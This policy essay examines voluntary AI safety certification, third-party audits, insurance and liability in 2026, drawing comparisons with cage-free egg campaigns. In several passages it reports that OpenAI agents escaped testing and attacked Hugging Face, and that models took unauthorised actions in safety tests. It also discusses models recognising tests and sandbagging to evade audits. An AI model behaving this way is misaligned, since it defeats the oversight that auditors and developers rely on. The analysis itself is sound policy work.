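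On 4 December King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, in front of executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. One principle is that developers and businesses that deploy AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harms proportionately. The principles are not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

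### The evaluators OpenAI let in

On 16 November, before the December deadline, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups and described them as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Group | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
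| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward | One training run; a broader second assessment is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; it cannot publish results on models that OpenAI keeps internal |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

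Depending on the task, these groups can see unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring records, and can talk to the researchers responsible. This is a much closer inspection than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which looks at a company's procedures. Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

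In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with evaluators but argues that they fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September, which was to match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements are short pilots that give the evaluators no access to the company's Slack messages and limit whom they can talk to. None of the groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

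Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed made the same complaint. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. Former employees may have a grievance, but these three had worked closely with METR on its report about the Hugging Face attack, so they knew how such a collaboration runs. Mowshowitz accepts that the agreements may well satisfy the accord. If so, OpenAI can keep its promise to the White House while breaking the stronger one its chief executive made 17 days earlier.

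The agreements may also show how little the accord has changed so far. OpenAI pointed to years of earlier work with outside evaluators, so it already had some of the practice that the accord asks for. The evaluators face a technical problem too, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

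### When a broken promise counts as deception

A company can break the law by misleading people about a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against TRUSTe on this basis, because TRUSTe had missed yearly checks it had promised to do. The Cato Institute reports the argument that the FTC could do the same to AI companies, since their commitments were public. The political signals are less encouraging. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

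Whether a case could succeed depends on the wording. A company makes a false statement if it announces that it has hired an outside auditor when it has not. A promise of "robust internal processes and controls" is much harder to challenge, because the company can argue that any set of controls is robust. Its lawyers might add that the White House published the December dates, and that the company itself never promised the public anything so definite.

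A lawsuit in California will test a similar theory. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office alleges in the complaint that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The office also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The case concerns OpenAI's own statements and conduct and does not rely on the accord.

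California is suing under a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he calls risky. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer has found the same problem, and that it has since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the state wins on the deception claim, breaking a voluntary safety promise could become expensive, at least in California.

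The risk of such lawsuits could also lead companies to promise less, much as suppliers were guarded in their fact sheets for public agencies because they worried about competitors. Lawyers could reasonably advise an AI company to stick to words like "robust" and "aim". A developer that stays out of the accord can't be sued for breaking it, so on this point it is safer than one that signs.

Cato also has the opposite worry, that an administration could use uncertainty in the accord to punish developers it dislikes. The accord does not limit what the government may do to a company it believes has broken its commitments, or settle whether a good audit would protect the company.

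### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, but they did not create an organisation to write them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a separate plan to create one, which grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

Hassabis published his proposal in July 2026, a month after the American government suddenly placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. Anthropic had to switch both models off worldwide for two weeks. The companies therefore had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to want a predictable process.

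Hassabis wanted a body that the AI companies would fund and the government would back, with a board of mostly independent technical experts. At first, developers would voluntarily submit a model up to 30 days before its release for tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The rules would cover foreign and open models but exempt start-ups and universities, according to TechCentral.

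The three companies were discussing a standards body before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. By the end of the month, the companies planned to go ahead without federal oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had wanted oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, as Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

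As of early December 2026, the companies had not announced a launch. The body would write rules on how companies test models before release and report safety incidents, and on how outside auditors become certified. Certifying auditors would fill one of the accord's gaps, but the companies that hire the auditors would also run the body that approves them.

The plan is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA has powers that the planned body would lack.

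| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who must belong | By law, nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public | Nobody |
| Who supervises it | The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency | No government body |
| Who pays | The industry | Probably the industry, as Hassabis proposed |
| What it can do to members | Fine them, suspend them or expel them | Not yet announced |

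An AI company that disliked a ruling from the Standards Authority could resign and release its model the next day, whereas a broker that FINRA expels generally cannot go on selling shares to the public. Responsible Care, which expelled nobody in its first decade, had a similar weakness. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". He argues that international standards bodies in finance succeeded because ignoring them was costly.

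Hassabis expects companies to volunteer for testing because it would mark them as leading developers, which he called "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". That prestige may attract companies, but it gives them little reason to stay after a bad test result. They would have a stronger reason if customers or insurers insisted on membership. Chinese developers are a further problem because some of them publish their models' weights, and no organisation can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

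### Antitrust law and the charge of a cartel

A standards body run by three competitors must also comply with antitrust law, which forbids rivals from agreeing to limit competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) warns that companies risk breaking this law if they share safety information directly, and proposes a government or private body as a go-between. FINRA faces less antitrust risk because a federal agency supervises its rules.

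Agreeing on how to test models is probably legally safer than agreeing to delay their release, since a delay keeps a product from customers. The Dutch competition authority rejected the supermarkets' Chicken of Tomorrow agreement for a similar reason, after finding that it would cost shoppers more than the benefit was worth to them. American law applies different standards, but a joint slowdown in AI would also raise the question of who decides whether the added safety is worth the delay.

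In July 2026 Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bipartisan bill for a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Such a narrow exemption would not obviously cover joint limits on what the companies build.

Some critics think the large companies want safety rules because the rules would hurt smaller rivals. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts the need for guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. Cohere's signature on the Paris call fits that position, since a wider group of companies backed the call.

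David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, argues that safety requirements impose fixed costs that only large companies can afford. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.05 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $10 billion, but half at a start-up with sales of $10 million. Exempting start-ups, as Hassabis proposed, would largely answer this objection. However, safety advocates point out that small models can also be dangerous, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards.

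In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the warnings are sincere but the companies issuing them are commercially vulnerable. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that freely downloadable models were about four months behind the leading closed American ones. A safety rule that slowed the developers of those models would be worth a lot to OpenAI and Anthropic, whatever their motives for supporting it.

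### Protection from lawsuits for certified companies

Ball proposes a legal reward for certification. The government would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. An AI developer could choose one, pass its checks and submit to a yearly audit. People harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model would then be unable to sue the developer. For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's chatbot to defraud pensioners, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer.

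A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It would not cover harm from a model that escaped during testing, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI. The government could also withdraw a certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every company it had approved. This penalty should make certifiers careful, but it would also hurt careful developers who had picked the wrong certifier, so officials might hesitate to use it.

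Certification that shields developers from misuse claims may not make anyone safer if the standard is easy to meet. Suppose those claims cost a careful developer $30 million a year and a careless one $60 million, and that certification costs $20 million. Both would join, saving $10 million and $40 million respectively, without changing anything they do, and victims would lose $90 million a year in compensation.

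A stricter standard might make the careless developer spend another $30 million a year on safeguards. The developer would still save $10 million by joining, and fewer people would be harmed. But if the safeguards cost more than $40 million, the developer would stay out, so the size of the reward limits how demanding the standard can be. The public gains only if the safeguards prevent more harm than the lost compensation would have repaired.

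The reward is also valuable only if developers expect to lose lawsuits. If courts usually dismissed claims over misuse, few companies would pay for protection from them. For now the law is unsettled. Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, according to Duball. This uncertainty probably makes legal protection more attractive to a company than its average legal bill would suggest.

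Ball wants several certifiers so that they compete to find better methods. But they might instead compete by being quick and cheap, as some examiners do in the market for SOC 2 reports. Ball's plan includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and the strongest is probably the threat that a certifier could lose its licence. A single body like FINRA would avoid competition over leniency, but developers would have no alternative if it wrote bad rules.

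A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI developers, who could then have used their certificates as a defence in some lawsuits over harm. The legislature instead passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

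### Turning the promises into law

California's act requires companies to do what the Seoul signatories had promised to do voluntarily. Other states are following, according to Tam's *United States*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028. Auditors in Illinois, at least, will be able to check companies against legal requirements, which the White House accord does not provide.

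Some of the companies now also ask for federal law. On 30 November Amodei suggested that Congress consider compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators based inside AI companies. He also suggested requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and giving the government power to block training or release. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint from Axios. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

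Amodei's argument about universal compliance is hard to dispute, since Amazon and Microsoft were free to stay out of the accord and so is any new developer. Whether a law would do better depends on who checks compliance and what they may do to a company that fails. Trump still opposes federal legislation. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, tests before release, incident reports and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November.

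## Which lessons carry over to safety certificates for AI models

Until a law binds every AI developer, the pressure to hold a safety certificate has to come from campaigners, customers or insurers, as it did for eggs, Dutch chicken and data security. Most differences between the AI industry and those markets make such pressure harder to apply, but the small number of AI developers makes it easier.

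### Harm to strangers

A bank asks its software suppliers for SOC 2 reports because a leak of its data would cost it money, but it has much less reason to pay for proof that an AI supplier's next model will not attack another company.

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it could not respond by cancelling an order. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million in computing power for shared defences. OpenAI had not agreed to this, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the American think tank CSIS.

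Many companies paid a few cents more per egg to improve the welfare of hens. AI buyers may likewise pay more to protect strangers whom an AI accident could hurt, if the cost stays small. But one customer's choice hardly changes the risk of a disaster, so each has a reason to let others pay, as Californian shoppers did before they voted to ban cages. A commitment that covers all of a developer's models avoids this problem, but an optional certified version at a higher price would not.

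### Few sellers and many buyers

Persuading half a dozen AI developers to seek certification should be easier than persuading thousands of farms. Examiners can also inspect each developer much more closely. RSPCA Assured visits its members little more than once a year, whereas OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo Research work on one set of questions for four months.

AI developers also have power over their customers because there are so few developers. In the Netherlands, a few supermarket chains could set terms for hundreds of chicken farms, whereas in AI, thousands of businesses buy from a handful of developers. CSIS reports that large companies routinely accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because they would otherwise have to do without the most capable models. OpenAI's standard contract limits the company's liability to the fees the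 customer paid in the previous 12 months.

The one exception is that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all promise to protect business customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. Many customers face that risk themselves and can understand it, but none has the same stake in how a developer tests its unreleased models.

### The cage-free campaigns as a model

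In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky argued that people who want safer AI should consider an approach similar to that of the cage-free campaigns. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, which funded many of those campaigns, and now works at Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy took up farm animal welfare, many advocates were handing out vegan leaflets or hoping for a ban on factory farming. Others asked individual companies for cage-free pledges, and a small protest was often enough to get one. Pledges came faster once the first companies had agreed. Karnofsky thinks the cage-free campaigns did more good than anything else Open Philanthropy funded.

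The main condition for the method to work, which he gave himself, is that the changes cost companies little and help animals noticeably. He believes that AI offers many similar changes and that advocates neglect them while they wait for legislation. He also said he sees no way to reduce AI risk to a low level without government policy. He is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company, so it suits him if campaigners ask AI companies only for cheap changes, but his argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

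Karnofsky expects AI companies to resist protests better than food companies did, and thinks more of the work will be deciding what to ask for. "No cages" is a short demand that an inspector can easily check. Nobody has an equally short demand for AI that would make a large difference. But AI companies compete for scarce researchers partly by claiming to care about safety, so they could lose staff over bad publicity. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was doubtful, pointing out that xAI was still hiring after the press reported that its model had called itself Hitler.

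Critics of the comparison object that the cost of an AI safety check is harder to predict than the cost of a welfare commitment. At American prices in March 2026, a restaurant chain that uses 100 million eggs a year would pay about $4 million more for cage-free ones. It can calculate this in advance, and it will probably give in to a campaign that threatens to cost it $5 million. Suppose instead that a safety check delays the main model of an AI developer with sales of $10 billion a year by two months, and the developer loses a tenth of its sales during that time. The delay costs about $170 million, and more if the customers stay with a rival or investors follow them. No one can put an upper limit on the loss if the leading developer ends up with most of the market.

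Such costs can lead a company to drop a promise, as Anthropic did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to list levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and it included a commitment to pause development, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund. Anthropic replaced that commitment in 2026. It argues in the new policy that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Karnofsky, defending the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had always warned in the old policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. KFC and Nando's similarly dropped their expensive pledge on slower-growing chicken breeds but kept the cheaper promises on space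 and light.

Competition also makes a scandal more damaging. A developer that would be badly hurt by a two-month delay would also be hurt by losing a team of researchers to a rival, so its staff probably have more power over it than diners have over a restaurant. Campaigns therefore have a fair chance of winning measures that cost money but take little time, such as giving auditors access, publishing their findings and reporting accidents. They have much less chance of winning a delay unless several developers accept it together, which raises problems under competition law.

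### One developer outside the scheme

If one restaurant chain stops buying eggs from caged hens, the hens that supply it benefit whatever other chains do. Critics say AI is different because a single careless developer that stays outside the certification scheme for even a few months could cause the disaster everyone else was working to prevent.

An example with invented numbers helps to show how much one developer outside a certification scheme matters. Five careful developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and a sixth, careless one has a 5 per cent chance. Certification cuts the risk at any developer that joins to a fifth of what it was. If accidents at different companies are independent, the chance of at least one accident in a year before any of them joins is 1 − (0.99⁵ × 0.95), or about 9.7 per cent.

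| Who joins | Chance of an accident in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.66% | 64% |
| The five careful developers | 5.95% | 46% |
| Only the careless developer | 5.85% | 45% |
| All six | 1.99% | 18% |

Certifying the five careful developers lowers the yearly risk by 3.7 points, nearly half of the 7.7-point reduction from certifying all six. Certifying only the careless developer lowers it slightly more than certifying the other five. This is a problem for voluntary schemes, because producers already close to the standard are usually the first to join.

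The gain could still disappear if customers who dislike the limits on certified models moved to the sixth developer, and it then grew faster and took more risks. If its yearly risk rose from 5 to 8.75 per cent, the total would be back at 9.7 per cent. Researchers found something similar in Indonesia, where forest clearing elsewhere offset the reductions on certified palm oil plantations.

The assumption that certification cuts risk by 80 per cent, to a fifth of its original level, is also generous. Estimates of how much Responsible Care reduced chemical accidents range from about 15 to 69 per cent. With a 15 per cent reduction, the risk would fall only from 9.7 to about 8.3 per cent even if all six joined.

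Karnofsky says he does not want a world where the leading companies take good precautions and those behind them take worse ones, but he told 80,000 Hours that it "could still be a heck of a lot safer" than one in which nobody had tried. He also expects that several responsible companies could use their own AI systems to detect and counter dangerous ones. If he is right, an accident at the sixth developer would do less harm, and the table does not account for this.

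Models that anyone can download make this problem harder. By the Mozilla estimate, they were only about four months behind the leading closed American models. A customer who finds certified models too expensive or too restrictive can run one of these instead and remove its safeguards. Cage-free eggs also competed with cheap caged ones. But a supermarket can stop stocking caged eggs and a state can ban their sale, while nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

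Downloadable models therefore limit how much cost or inconvenience a scheme can add before customers leave. Certifying the leaders can still help, because new dangerous abilities usually appear first in the most capable models. Handling those models carefully would give everyone else about four months to prepare, for example by repairing the software flaws that a new model can find.

### What an audit can establish

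*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) gives the fullest account of what auditors could find out about an AI developer. It proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditors see and how far they rely on the company's own statements.

| Level | Access | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months testing one system, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
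| 2 | Months, with partial access to the models' workings, internal records and interviews with staff | Sloppy practice and a flattering choice of test results | Fraud, and faults in anything they did not sample | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years, with full access and the right to examine anything | Most concealment and large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
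| 4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, checks on hardware and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. In January they judged that only level 1 was possible immediately, expected level 2 to be possible by mid-2026, and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 for the most advanced.

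At level 1, an auditor could report that three weeks of testing had produced no evidence that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could add that the company's own test results were reproducible and that it had followed its rules for releasing that model. This would go well beyond an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it would not be a finding that the company is safe.

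OpenAI's November agreements give evaluators much of the access that level 2 requires, but their scope is too narrow, because none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

An accurate audit of one model can also give a false picture of the company. A developer may run dozens of models, including some that it never releases, and auditors may see only the best-behaved one. The developer may give a harmless model access to new tools the day after the audit. It may protect its public product well but guard the model's weights poorly. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested with their safeguards switched off, so an audit of the company's released products would not have covered them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company.

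The small number of developers also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Financial auditors treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees as a threat to their independence. An auditor whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get about 17 per cent from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that the threshold for AI may have to be higher, and they wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that do not make them depend on the companies they judge. At level 3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay, as happened with the more truthful auditors in Gujarat.

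Many of the co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI and would gain from more auditing, such as METR, Apollo Research and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The paper nevertheless openly describes what audits miss.

Their definition of a frontier system, which affects who should join, includes any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best. Downloadable models four months behind would therefore need at least a level 1 audit. But their example rule for the most advanced group covers only companies that have come within three months of the best, so the same models would narrowly avoid level 2.

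### How long a result stays true

RSPCA Assured's certificates last 12 months, which makes sense because a cage-free barn will still be cage-free a year later. But Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an AI audit may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models, filters and tools.

If a developer replaces its main model every four months and a level 2 audit takes three, an audit that starts on release day covers the current model for one month in four. An audit that finishes before release covers the model from the start but may delay the release by three months, the kind of burden developers resist most.

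Brundage and colleagues would check the parts of the company that change faster more often. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as who may approve a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious accident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the product continuously for changes. The certificate would name the model version and settings it covers, and would lapse when these changed significantly. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as significant. If every small update cancelled the certificate, customers would soon ignore the cancellations.

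### Models that notice a test

A farmer who expects an inspector can remove dead birds but cannot change the breed in a day. Much of the RSPCA's standard covers things that, like breed, cannot be changed quickly, which may be why Crowe's unannounced visits found about as many breaches as planned ones. Surprise matters more for checking how workers treat animals, and even then it only helps until they know the inspector has arrived.

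AI testers have a worse version of the inspector's problem, because the model may recognise the test. Keeping the date secret does not prevent this, since an artificial task can reveal that it is a test. If a model takes a forbidden action in 5 per cent of ordinary tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, it will misbehave in only 0.5 per cent of tests. In 200 tests, an auditor should expect one violation instead of ten, and has more than a one in three chance of seeing none.

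A model may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities to avoid triggering stricter safeguards. Researchers call this sandbagging. In January, nearly a year ago, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors had at least a few months before models could plan sophisticated ways of undermining an audit.

They suggest that auditors make tests resemble real use, confirm that the model they test is the one customers get, and examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers. They also suggest that developers promise not to keep the test questions or train on them. Auditors can plant marked data among the questions to check later whether a developer broke that promise. Keeping test questions secret may not always make scores more informative, however. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for AI models and found that withholding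 the questions narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The simulation is simplified, and they offer it as a source of ideas for real studies.

Tests are still useful because they catch many problems. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. A failed test is strong evidence of a problem, but a certificate records only passes, which are weak evidence that a model has none.

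AI auditors have one advantage over farm inspectors, which is that a developer can record nearly everything its models do for customers and staff, and a model has less reason to suspect a test during ordinary work. Sampling those records resembles watching footage from a slaughterhouse's cameras. The method works only if the company hands over complete records, and at levels 1 and 2 auditors cannot confirm that they are complete. Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections only at level 4, whereas RSPCA Assured already makes unannounced visits to farms.

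### What insurers ask for

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Fire insurance underwriters founded the American association that has written fire codes since 1896. Many building owners follow those codes because they cannot get insurance otherwise.

Insurers are also starting to ask AI companies and their customers for evidence. Underwriters want records of bias tests, rules for human oversight, evaluation results and model cards (developers' summaries of a model's abilities and limits), according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). Mondaq's *Insuring AI* also lists performance monitoring, audit trails and checks on suppliers. Before setting a price, insurers often run simulations to measure how frequently a system makes mistakes, which amounts to an audit, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*,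 reprinted from The Wall Street Journal.

Some insurance policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its stated purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A customer with such a policy has a reason to ask for fresh evidence whenever the developer replaces the model. The result is close to the expiring certificate that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

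AI insurance limits are small compared with the largest potential losses. Specialist AI policies generally cover up to $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single legal dispute. It acknowledges in its prospectus that even the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports.

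A low coverage limit weakens an insurer's incentive to reward safety. If a safeguard makes a $100 billion disaster one percentage point less likely, it is worth $1 billion to the public. An insurer that would pay out at most $300 million saves only $3 million on average, so it has no reason to offer a larger discount. Insurers will therefore care more about frequent, moderate claims than about the disasters that worry safety researchers most.

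Many insurers are leaving the market instead of setting conditions. By April 2026, American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies, according to CSIS. Insurers mainly fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make AI developers buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. CSIS finds the comparison imperfect, because a reactor accident happens in one place while a faulty model would cause losses at thousands of businesses.

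Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, described by CSIS, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and paid their customers' ransoms. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more hopeful and expect an AI insurance market to develop without government help. From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will sell small American firms a policy for AI agents that exceed their authority or act without approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. That policy protects businesses that use AI, but developers and the public still bear the risk from unreleased models.

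Insurance might also strengthen the White House accord. David Sacks suggested that an insurer could refuse to cover a company's executives if an internal report under the accord had already warned of a safety problem, Hindustan Times reports. Executives would then have a personal reason to fix problems the auditors found, but also a reason to keep warnings out of writing, which would leave the auditors with fewer records to review.

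### What public and corporate buyers ask for

Governments buy a lot of software and could require an audit before buying it, as Sainsbury's required certification for eggs. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for areas such as health and defence, with a stated level of assurance and accredited auditors. They see it as a compromise between requiring audits of every developer and doing nothing. It would not affect companies that sell nothing to governments. Safe Superintelligence, for example, may not sell to anyone for some time.

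Public agencies currently ask for much less than a level 2 audit. The GovAI Coalition's fact sheets, for example, often give no performance results.

Corporate customers are stricter about what affects them directly. They ask for SOC 2 reports and increasingly for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. With little effort or expense, they could also ask for a summary of an independent audit of the model. A single customer with no other supplier would fail, but many asking at once might succeed, especially if one developer already had the audit and used it to win business.

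The closest equivalents to the Dutch supermarkets are probably the big cloud companies, which sell AI models to thousands of businesses. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google offered only models with a level 2 audit, most developers would have a strong reason to get one. But Google would be setting the rule for its own models as well as its rivals', and neither Amazon nor Microsoft has signed even the White House accord.
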